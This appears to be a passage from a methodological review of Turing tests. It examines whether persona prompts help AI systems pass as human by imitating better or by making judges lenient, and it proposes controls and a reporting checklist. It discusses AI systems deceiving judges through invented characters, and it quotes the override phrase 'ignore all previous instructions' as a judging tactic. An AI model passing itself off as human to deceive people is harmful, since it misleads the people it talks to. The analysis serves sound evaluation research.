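With those two questions, raters would catch much of what let PARRY and Goostman pass as human. Goostman's guess that a camel has three legs is specific but wrong, and "I forgot it" could follow almost any question. But raters would have to apply the rules as written, and if they believed they were reading a child's replies, they might accept "I forgot it" as a sensible thing for a child to write.

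ACUTE-Eval, a method that Li, Weston and Roller published in 2019, returned to comparing systems but asked evaluators a specific question. Evaluators read two complete conversations side by side and choose, for example, which speaker sounds more human, which is more knowledgeable or which they would rather talk to for a long time. A chatbot with the persona of a cheeky schoolboy could win on the question about long conversations and lose on knowledge, and a single vote for the "better" answer would not show that difference.

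Spot The Bot, from Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), is closer to a Turing test. Chatbots talk to each other, and people read stretches of the conversations and mark each speaker as human, bot or undecided. Because the stretches vary in length, the method can estimate how long each bot can talk before people recognise it as a bot. People may accept a persona as the excuse for one strange reply but not for the fifth, so this measure could show when a persona stops working. But the researchers aimed to rank chatbots and did not test the same bot with and without a persona.

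### Language models as judges

Many developers now have a language model choose the better answer, which is faster and cheaper than asking people. These models learned from human writing, and often from human ratings, and they share some human preferences. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026), a paper on the side effects of giving chatbots a particular style, cites research by Feuer and colleagues showing that model judges often favour pleasing replies over factual substance. Wu and Aji's experiment, whose judges included language models, also found a bias towards well-written but false answers.

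*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), one of the studies behind Arena's style control, found that changes such as adding invented references to an answer could sway both people and language models. Such references resemble an expert persona because they make the writer seem like an authority without improving the answer.

Sun and colleagues' experiments on expectations come closest to persona framing. Statements made before a judgment also swayed language models, and the results suggest that a judge model told to expect little would mark a reply down rather than make allowances for it. But those statements described quality rather than a character, and a model that reads "the writer is 13" might respond quite differently. The evidence on model judges and arena voters shows a preference for polished, confident and agreeable replies much more clearly than a willingness to excuse a child's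 mistakes.

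## How can lowered standards be told apart from better imitation?

The surest way to tell them apart is to show judges the same transcript under different personas. If judges find it more human when told the witness is 13, they must be reading it differently, because the text is the same. None of the Turing tests described so far did this. Their scores can show a general readiness to say "human", but cannot separate judges' leniency towards one character from the system's skill in playing it.

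### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a statistical method from the 1950s for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, can partly distinguish lowered standards from better imitation. It assumes that each conversation leaves the judge with an impression on a scale from machine-like to human-like. These impressions vary, even between witnesses of the same kind, and the theory assumes they follow a bell curve. The judge says "human" when the impression is above a threshold.

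If H is the rate at which judges call humans human and F the rate at which they call machines human, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z turns a percentage into a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that humans and machines make, so a value of 0 means judges cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the threshold, and it is negative when judges lean towards "human".

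In Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test, judges identified 67 per cent of the humans as human, which gives a z(H) of 0.44. The table uses that figure for all three machines.

| Machine | Pass rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 | 0.17 |

Judges could easily tell ELIZA from a person but had trouble with GPT-4. These estimates are rough, because GPT-4's true pass rate could plausibly lie between 44 and 63 per cent, and that uncertainty alone would put d′ between about 0.6 and 0.1. Each judge also gave only one verdict, so the figures describe the group. Because some judges are stricter than others, pooling their verdicts usually makes them look a little less sensitive than they are individually.

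The values of c differ between GPT-4 and ELIZA because the midpoint from which c is measured moved, not because judges were lenient towards GPT-4 and strict with ELIZA. The judges did not know which witness they would meet, so they could hardly have set a different threshold for each. GPT-4 made a more human impression than ELIZA, so the midpoint between it and the humans was higher on the scale, and the same threshold fell below it.

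### What the two numbers can't separate

Suppose a machine starts with ELIZA's results, and its pass rate then rises either because evaluators lower their standards or because the machine imitates people better. Assume that either change is half a standard deviation in size.

| What changes | Humans judged human | Machines judged human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 1.21 | 0.17 |
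| Judges become more lenient towards everyone | 83% | 39% | 1.21 | −0.33 |
| Judges become more lenient towards the machine's character only | 67% | 39% | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| The machine writes more like a person | 67% | 39% | 0.71 | −0.08 |

General leniency is easy to recognise because it raises the pass rates of both humans and machines and leaves d′ unchanged. If only the machine plays a foreign schoolboy, allowances for foreign schoolboys raise only the machine's pass rate. d′ then falls just as it would if the machine had become a better mimic, so the last two rows are identical. A fall in d′ is therefore evidence of better imitation only if the human witnesses play the same character.

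A change in c also doesn't show what caused it. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated observers who had to say whether a line was long or short. The lines had tails that made them look longer or shorter than they were, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The observers kept their threshold at 6 centimetres throughout, and only the apparent length changed. Yet c moved while d′ stayed the same, so a researcher who took c for a measure of strategy would have wrongly concluded that the observers had become readier to say "long". A persona raises the same problem, because a judge may accept a reply that still seems rather mechanical, or the boy's supposed age may make the reply seem human.

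Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their experiments partly to find out whether judges were simply credulous. Its low pass rate makes that unlikely. But ELIZA did not have the young persona given to the language models, so it could not be used to test whether judges made allowances for that persona. To test that, Jones and Bergen would have needed a weak program with the same persona as the language models, just as RANDOM-PARRY was a weak program with the same persona as PARRY.

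### Choosing between two witnesses

In a three-party test, the judge compares two impressions and picks the more human one. Both vary, so the difference between them varies more than either does alone, by a factor of √2. The formula for sensitivity corrects for this:

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

Accuracy is the share of rounds in which the judge picks the real human. The table applies the formula to the combined five-minute results of Jones and Bergen's 2026 study.

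| Machine | Rounds won by the machine | Judges' accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 31 of 133 | 77% | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 50 of 141 | 65% | 0.53 |
| LLaMa without persona | 47 of 123 | 62% | 0.42 |
| LLaMa with persona | 139 of 247 | 44% | −0.22 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 185 of 254 | 27% | −0.86 |

ELIZA's 1.03 is fairly close to its 1.21 in the two-party test, which is some reassurance that the two formulas measure the same thing.

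A negative d′ means that the machine seemed more human than the real people on average. Such a machine can still be distinguishable from a person. A judge who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 with its persona would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Judges separated it from real people almost as consistently as they separated ELIZA, but in the wrong direction. Jones and Bergen accept that this could be called a failure of indistinguishability, but reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine may seem more human than most.

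One way to get a negative value is to read a real clue backwards. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two explanations of it, one by a person and one by a language model. GPT-4's explanations tended to be longer. When GPT-4 itself served as the judge and had to find the AI's explanation, it correctly favoured the longer one, with a d′ of 0.79. When it had to find the human's, it favoured the longer one again, and d′ was −1.11. (Zhao and colleagues leave out the √2 correction, so their values run about 1.4 times as high as those in the table.)

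People judging GPT-4.5 may have made a similar mistake by treating slang and missing full stops as stronger evidence of a human than they were. But the d′ of −0.86 could also have resulted from judges excusing the character's evasions, or merely liking the character.

### Can a machine win by superficial tricks?

Jones and Bergen consider whether their models passed because of superficial tricks, such as using grammar and vocabulary that judges don't associate with an AI. They argue that such tricks alone aren't enough to pass, although superficial faults can make a model fail. Each round compares the model directly with a person, so to succeed it has to seem more human than half the people it is compared with.

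When a judge has to reject one of two witnesses, general leniency gives neither an advantage. Leniency towards one character still favours the witness playing that character.

However, an excuse can at best cancel the evidence from an error. In the earlier probability example, a misunderstanding by a supposed adult multiplied the odds that the witness was human by 5/50. A perfect excuse would raise that multiplier to 1, leaving the odds unchanged. A machine with a perfect excuse for every error is in the same position as a witness who made none. Against a person who also gave no cause for suspicion, it should win only half its rounds.

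To win more than half, the machine needs some other advantage. Judges may take its errors as evidence that it is human, as some did with ignorance in the 2026 study, in which case the multiplier is above 1. The machine may also be more pleasant to talk to, or write more like judges expect a person to write.

The human witness's faults can also give the system an advantage. Suppose a system posing as a teenager and an ordinary adult both dodge a question, and the judge multiplies the odds of being human by 0.8 for the teenager but by 0.2 for the adult. The judge now considers the teenager four times as likely as the adult to be the human, despite their identical behaviour. An excuse that only neutralises errors can therefore push the system's win rate above 50 per cent if it applies to only one witness and the humans make errors too. Judges in these tests regularly held slow or evasive replies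 against real people.

Jones and Bergen's explanation of why GPT-4.5 beat real people also weakens their argument. They write that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's "internal model" of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. In a direct comparison, the machine has to outscore a real person, but the judge still chooses the criteria. If the judge's idea of a human consists largely of typos and slang, a machine can use a superficial trick to beat a person who spells correctly.

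GPT-4.5 needed conversational ability to win, since tricks alone would not be enough for a program that could not hold a conversation. But it could hold one with or without its persona. The persona prompt made the difference between losing and winning, and some of what it added was superficial.

### Measuring the text as well as the judge

If a persona works by improving the imitation, the text should become harder to tell from human writing, whoever reads it. Zhao and colleagues tested the text and the reader separately, though without personas. They used only explanations that scored as correct, so that wrong answers could not reveal the source. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. The researchers then tested whether a simple statistical model could identify the source from 12 features, including length, typing errors and punctuation.

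The statistical model was right 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4's explanations and 93 per cent for GPT-5's. People did much worse. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, their sensitivity fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to find the AI's explanation and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the human's. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks when judging its own explanations. The newer model's text was therefore somewhat closer to human writing, but it still contained plenty of clues that people missed. Many still relied on length, which had been a useful clue for GPT-4's explanations but was not much use for GPT-5's.

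Researchers could do the same with persona prompts, since Jones and Bergen have published their transcripts. If the persona improved the imitation, a statistical model should be less accurate at separating GPT-4.5 from people when the prompt is present. If its accuracy does not fall, the persona must have worked mainly by influencing the judges. That result would still not prove that the judges lowered their standards, because they could have applied a bad standard rather than a low one, such as overrating slang as a sign of humanity.

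### Crossing the label with the behaviour

An experiment could separate the two causes by varying them independently. Researchers would collect transcripts of a model writing in its usual style and in a persona's style, then remove any mention of age or origin. They would tell some readers that the witness had presented itself as an adult native speaker and others that it had presented itself as a foreign teenager. Every transcript would appear under both labels.

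The next table shows the percentage of readers who would say "human" under each of four explanations. The numbers are invented, and every transcript contains a poor answer.

| Explanation | Usual style, adult label | Usual style, teenager label | Persona style, adult label | Persona style, teenager label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character excuses the poor answer | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| The style is a better imitation | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
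| Both, independently | 30 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| The style convinces only when it fits the character | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Existing experiments that compare a model with and without a persona prompt correspond roughly to the first and last columns. The rise from 30 to 50 is the same under three of the four explanations, so those experiments cannot distinguish these three, but the middle columns can. An experiment with about 90 readers in each column would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two columns. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference, it would need about 350 readers in each.

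A label might also raise scores because readers like teenagers. To check this, the researchers would add transcripts without any poor answers. Liking should raise those scores too, whereas lowered standards should not, because there are no poor answers to excuse. The label might even lower the scores, since a good answer is weaker evidence of a human when it comes from a child, as in the earlier probability example. If the label raised the scores of bad transcripts and slightly lowered those of good ones, that would be strong evidence that readers were excusing poor answers.

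The experiment should also include human transcripts under the same labels, so that the researchers can calculate d′ and c for each character. If the teenager label lowers d′ for identical transcripts, better imitation cannot be the reason. The label must say only what the witness claimed, because telling readers that the witness "is" 13 also tells them that it is human.

A judge who believes a witness is 13 may ask easier questions, but an experiment with transcripts can't detect this because its judges don't ask any. Researchers could capture that effect in a second experiment with live chats, by showing each judge a randomly chosen profile beside the conversation. The model would not know which profile the judge had seen, but its replies would still vary with the judge's questions. The live experiment would therefore measure the profile's total effect, while the transcript experiment would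 measure only its effect on how judges read a conversation.

### The closest existing studies

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Khadpe and colleagues changed a travel bot's label while its hidden operators behaved the same, but participants did not have to decide whether it was human. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) gave transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 test to new judges, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which shows that old conversations can be reused, but it did not relabel them. *Represented but misread* (2026) told language models judging German texts that AI had written 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts. Changing this figure should shift the judges' criterion but not their sensitivity.

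Only Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, independently varied a writer's apparent identity and writing style and asked readers whether they suspected AI. They showed Americans press releases attributed to invented freelancers, whose names and photographs suggested a gender, race or nationality. People wrote all the releases, but the researchers made half sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rare words. Each reader saw both styles from both groups being compared and rated how likely it was that AI had produced each text.

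In the gender experiment, 334 readers suspected men and women about equally when the writing was plain, but suspected men more when it was wordy. The writer's gender therefore changed how readers judged the same style, which is a simple form of persona framing. In a second experiment, race made no significant difference.

The nationality experiment most closely resembles Goostman's case, and in it a foreign identity did not protect writers from suspicion. The 272 readers suspected writers with East Asian names and faces 42 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for writers who seemed to be white Americans. The difference was no longer significant after controlling for writing style, and wordiness raised suspicion of both groups similarly.

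This is weak evidence against the idea that foreignness excuses poor answers. The press releases contained no learner's mistakes that a foreign identity could explain. Readers also judged whether a person had used AI, not whether the writer was an AI. Kadoma and colleagues had predicted more suspicion of foreign writers because people assume that non-native speakers need help with their English. A clumsy sentence in a chat might instead reduce suspicion, since a writer with AI's help would presumably have avoided it.

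## How can an evaluation be protected against persona framing?

Comparisons are the most reliable way to protect an evaluation against persona framing. Evaluators can test the same system with and without its persona, compare it with people who fit that persona, and have a deliberately bad program adopt the same persona. The evidence is weaker for more obvious remedies, such as banning certain personas, lengthening the conversation and choosing expert judges. No evaluation needs every safeguard, because a persona that would distort a test of ability may be a legitimate part of a test of deception.

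### Rules about characters

An organiser can forbid a system to claim an age, an origin or an illness that would excuse its failures. Such a rule is easy to adopt and would have excluded the persona of the boy from Odessa. But it blocks only the excuses a system states, and judges can supply their own. At the Royal Society, they took two other programs for non-native speakers, although neither seems to have claimed to be one. A judge could also put any adult's poor answers down to boredom or joking.

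The best-known set of detailed rules does not restrict characters. In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which sets out their terms, allows both the computer and the human witnesses to lie and to invent a life history. A computer could therefore claim to be 13 and Ukrainian, although Kurzweil later objected when Goostman did so.

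Other terms provide the protection against persona framing. Three judges each interview the computer and three people they don't know, spending two hours on each interview. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

The ranking guards against general leniency, because a judge who calls all four human still has to put them in order. The requirement is not especially harsh. A computer that nobody could tell from the people would meet it at least half the time, since it would have an even chance of landing in the top two and ties count in its favour. But a judge can still excuse a supposed boy's mistakes and rank him above a dull adult.

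Two hours of questions offer better protection against a program like Goostman. When Kurzweil asked it ten questions, it complained three times that he had not said where he lived, twice after he had told it. But a session needs at least three trials, which take 72 hours of interviews and produce only nine verdicts on the computer. The bet is still open, and forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on Metaculus put the machine's chance of passing at 85 per cent.

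### Human witnesses who share the character

If a machine plays a foreign teenager, the organisers can recruit foreign teenagers as the human participants it is compared with, so that any allowance judges make for the character helps the machine and the humans equally.

The case for matching foils to the persona rests mostly on reasoning, since none of the Turing tests described here ran the same system against both matched and unmatched foils. The closest comparison is in Jones and Bergen's 2026 study, where the undergraduate foils were close in age to the 19-year-old that the models played. LLaMa with its persona won fewer rounds against them than against the older foils from Prolific. However, the judges also differed between the two groups, so the foils may not explain the drop. The students matched the character only in age, because nobody had asked them to be introverted or use slang.

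Matching also makes the judge's task legitimately harder, because a child's answers are harder than an adult's to tell from the machine's. Take the invented rates from the earlier probability example, where adults misunderstand 5 per cent of questions, children 25 per cent and the machine 50 per cent. Suppose a judge asks each witness one question, picks whoever misunderstands as the machine, and guesses if both or neither do. The judge will catch the machine 72.5 per cent of the time beside an adult but only 62.5 per cent beside a child. Asking more questions can make up for this. With ten questions each, a judge who picks the witness with more misunderstandings will catch the machine beside the child about 88 per cent of the time.

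Matching the human participants to the persona fails if they misunderstand as often as the machine does, because the judge then stays at 50 per cent accuracy however many questions they ask. It also fails if judges merely believe that the people are that erratic. PARRY was compared with real paranoid patients, which was a fair match, but the judges did not know how reliably those patients understood questions. An organiser could reduce this problem by letting judges read a few conversations with real members of the group beforehand. Recruiting such people can be difficult, especially if they are children or patients.

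### A bad program in the same role

RANDOM-PARRY was a useful control because it had PARRY's character without PARRY's way of choosing replies. Evaluators could make a modern equivalent by recording a persona model's replies to one judge and sending them, in the same order, to another judge who asks different questions. If the recorded replies did nearly as well as live ones, judges would be excusing almost any reply because of the character.

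ELIZA, the usual control, lacks the language models' persona, and its scores are also open to dispute. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that if only 76 per cent of judges can recognise ELIZA, something is wrong with the test. But some of those judges took ELIZA for a human because it seemed too rude to be an AI, a mistake an attentive person could make. A scrambled language model might get the same undeserved credit, so organisers should ask judges for their reasons. Controls also use up rounds that could be spent on the system under test.

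### Runs with and without the persona

Running the same model with and without its character shows how much the whole persona prompt adds. Rahimov and colleagues did this with a very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two tests. In the simple test, judges chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always the AI. In the enhanced test, judges first passed a short quiz, then talked to the AI and a person side by side for five minutes. The judge and the other person both earned a bonus if the judge was right.

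Without a persona, judges recognised the AI in 28 of 41 simple tests and 27 of 29 enhanced ones. When a prompt told the model to pose as a person, with typing errors, sarcasm and personal anecdotes, they recognised it in 18 of 41 and 22 of 31. The enhanced test raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points with or without the persona, but the persona lowered it by 24 points in the simple test and 22 in the enhanced one. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a better test can catch more machines without making judges less susceptible to a persona.

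The experiment also does not show which improvement helped, because the format, the time, the quiz and the money all changed together. Judges in the simple test met no humans, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have scored 100 per cent.

Language models are no more resistant to persona framing than people are. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute rounds and asked which conversation in each pair was with a human. The table shows how often the models and the original judges were right.

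| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original test | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the persona's effect, because the machines without a persona seem to include the weaker GPT-4o, which was never given one. Even so, both models lost more than 30 points.

GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable each word is to a language model, was about equally accurate with and without the persona. It was correct in 89 per cent of all pairs when given only the witnesses' messages. Statistical traces of a machine evidently remained in the text despite the persona. This does not prove that judges were lenient, because people cannot see word probabilities, and the persona may still have made the visible style more human.

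A detector can check whether the judges missed something, but it can miss things too. GPTZero was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which is not a language model, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time. Automated judges are less accurate on speech. The nine models tested in *Human or Machine?* averaged 45 per cent accuracy, and several labelled most of the dialogues human.

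A persona prompt changes the writing style and also supplies excuses, so evaluators can add a third version that has the casual style but no character. Showing the same transcripts under different labels separates the two causes more cleanly but needs more readers.

### Separate ratings and checkable answers

Asking judges to rate comprehension, knowledge and likeability separately prevents a charming manner from hiding a lack of understanding. Separate ratings showed that PARRY understood less than real patients did, even though judges who were asked to pick out the machine did no better than chance. These ratings require more judges or more time from each, and they fail if a judge, without saying so, rates a child persona's knowledge by the standards for children.

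An evaluation is safer from persona framing if it asks factual questions and counts the right answers. In a *New Yorker* article that Kurzweil quotes, the psychologist Gary Marcus reported asking Goostman what the television comedy *Cheers* was about. It replied that it hadn't watched the show. Marcus proposed making a program watch a video and then answer questions about it, so that this excuse wouldn't work.

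The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a simpler task, the Winograd schema. In a typical example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the question is what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program has to know something about objects and containers. A program that replies "I forgot" gets no credit, whereas one that guesses gets half the answers right.

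Researchers at a 2015 workshop on replacing the Turing test planned to make these schemas one event in a regular championship. The best program in the first contest, in 2016, answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. By 2019, language models were getting about 90 per cent of the published schemas right, close to human performance. The task had kept personas out, but it no longer separated machines from people, and the published examples could have been in the models' training data, so evaluators who use checkable questions have to keep writing new ones.

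Such questions also measure little of a system's conversational ability. A modern persona prompt may include an instruction to feign ignorance, which would make the model's score too low. To measure what a system can do, evaluators should ask the questions without the persona and count refusals as wrong answers.

### Imitating someone the judge knows

An invented character doesn't help a machine that has to imitate a particular person whom the judge knows. *Identity from the Outside* distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness, which a fictional persona can achieve. In the Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats for up to ten minutes with the real person and an impersonator, then says which is which.

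Wellyanto and colleagues first had ten groups of three friends play the game without a machine, taking turns in each role. Judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then tested their imitation of one author on 20 of his friends, without telling them that an AI was involved. When the system took the author's place and a friend pretended to be him, judges picked the system as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds. In the rounds described earlier, where the system faced the author himself, judges picked the author in 13 of 20.

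None of these results is distinguishable from guessing, so they don't show that the system was better than a friend or worse than the original. To meet the usual standard of significance, judges would have had to agree in 9 of 10 rounds or 15 of 20. If friends could recognise the author 65 per cent of the time, a test of 20 rounds would have only about a 25 per cent chance of showing it. About 90 rounds would raise that chance to 80 per cent.

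The interviews are more informative about how knowing someone helps. Judges noticed details that a stranger would have no reason to find significant. One recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system had seen the same exchange but did not respond to it. Another judge became suspicious when a player let an accusation of incompetence pass, because the author would have pushed back. Several noticed the system overdoing his habits, such as opening three messages in the same way.

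Other research gives the approach some support. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which current methods failed to fool acquaintances but did much better with strangers. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to machines. In its test, a language model questions a copy of its judge and then has to pass as the same type of model.

The game is hard to run on a large scale because it needs a willing target, an archive of private messages and enough friends. It also banned personal questions, which would have been an easy way to identify the author. Even friends can excuse odd replies, since the person they know may be tired or distracted. The author was answering two chats at once when he faced his imitation.

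### Longer sessions, better judges and stranger questions

Longer conversations expose a program with a small stock of replies, but the evidence is less encouraging for language models. Rahimov and colleagues describe a test with no time limit in which judges recognised GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time, but nobody ran the same test with a short limit for comparison. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute rounds, judges could not pick out models with personas. Hager and colleagues found no steady improvement as conversations grew longer, and they suggest that extra turns may also give a system more chances to stay in character. Jones and Bergen propose tests lasting an hour or more, which would show whether 15 minutes was too short.

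Expertise has not helped reliably either. In the 2026 study, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at spotting GPT-5's written explanations when asked to find the AI's text, but their experience made no clear difference when they were asked to find the human's. Judges in general were also more accurate when asked to find the AI's text. An organiser could easily word the task that way, although nobody has tested whether this weakens the effect of a persona.

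Paying judges by results has not been shown to help. Rahimov and colleagues offered a bonus, but they changed too many other things to show that it worked. In the Personal Imitation Game, human players earned money only for rounds they won, and the human judges still did not clearly beat chance.

Training evaluators in how to ask questions may be more promising. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges were most accurate in games where they said something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions with phrases like "ignore all previous instructions". Small talk about the weather and questions about human experiences were among the least effective approaches. Language models have plenty of writing about human experiences to imitate. A persona prompt also prepares the model for that kind of chat, but it may not cover how a character such as a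 bored 19-year-old would react to gibberish.

But few judges used the strange tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. To test whether the tactics themselves help, researchers could tell randomly chosen judges to use them. They could also let people practise with feedback, which Jones and Bergen's participants never received. Any benefit might be temporary, because developers can add instructions for dealing with gibberish, and a system with a teenage persona can reply "lol what". Suspicious judges may also start rejecting real people, so a study of training has to report how often they do.

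### When the persona belongs in the test

Some people would object to treating a persona as contamination. Every speaker has some character, including a language model without a persona prompt, which usually sounds like a polite assistant. Companies also release chatbots with personalities, so users may learn little about the product they will use from results for a version without one. A test of deception that banned personas such as a foreign teenager would underestimate how well a machine could deceive people, because a fraudster would choose whichever persona worked best.

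In the online game Human or Not, models had backstories, used slang and deliberately delayed their replies. Rahimov and colleagues argue that these features tested strategies of deception instead of the AI's raw ability. This criticism is valid only if the game was meant to measure ability.

A test of deception should allow any character and use judges who resemble the people who might be deceived. It should leave out matched foils, such as a real foreign teenager, if the likely victims would have no such person to compare with the machine. *Identity from the Outside* distinguishes how well a system fools a typical judge from how well it fools the most discerning one, and an evaluator of deception would want both figures. Runs without the persona are still useful because they show how much the danger depends on a prompt that anyone could write.

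Someone measuring ability needs to ask checkable questions outside the character and give no credit for plausible excuses. They may not need a conversation with a human foil. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a *Science* article that argues against evaluating AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person.

A company choosing between two assistants should test each with the persona that customers will meet, but ask separately whether people liked the assistant and whether its answers were correct. If it wants to compare the underlying models, it should give both the same persona.

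### A reporting checklist

In this invented example, a company tests Mika, a chatbot that claims to be a 17-year-old exchange student from Brazil. The company runs 500 five-minute, three-party rounds, 100 for each of five combinations of program and foil, and uses a new judge in each round. A reader would need at least the following information to interpret the result.

| What to report | Mika's evaluation |
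|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn whether the chatbot can pass as a person on a language-exchange site |
| Character and prompt | Full text published; the company tried three other characters first and dropped them |
| Judges | Adult users of the site, paid a bonus for a correct verdict |
| What judges knew | That some witnesses might be language learners |
| Win rate against ordinary adults | 62% with the full character, 55% with casual style only, 35% with neither |
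| Win rate against Brazilian students aged 18 to 20 | 51% with the full character, 14% for a control sending replies meant for another judge |
| Uncertainty | About 10 points either way for each rate |
| Checkable questions, outside the character | 18 of 20 correct, with refusals counted as wrong |

The casual style raised the win rate by 20 points, which is hard to explain by chance. The full character added another 7 points, which could be chance. The 11-point drop when the foils were Brazilian students could also be chance, but a similar drop would occur if judges had been making allowances for Mika's age and English. The control's win rate was 14 per cent, so judges did not accept just anything from a supposed learner.

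The company could fairly report that judges had trouble telling Mika from a person in five minutes. It would need several hundred more rounds to say whether the judges had lowered their standards. As evidence of what the model knows, it should cite the 18 correct answers rather than the 62 per cent.
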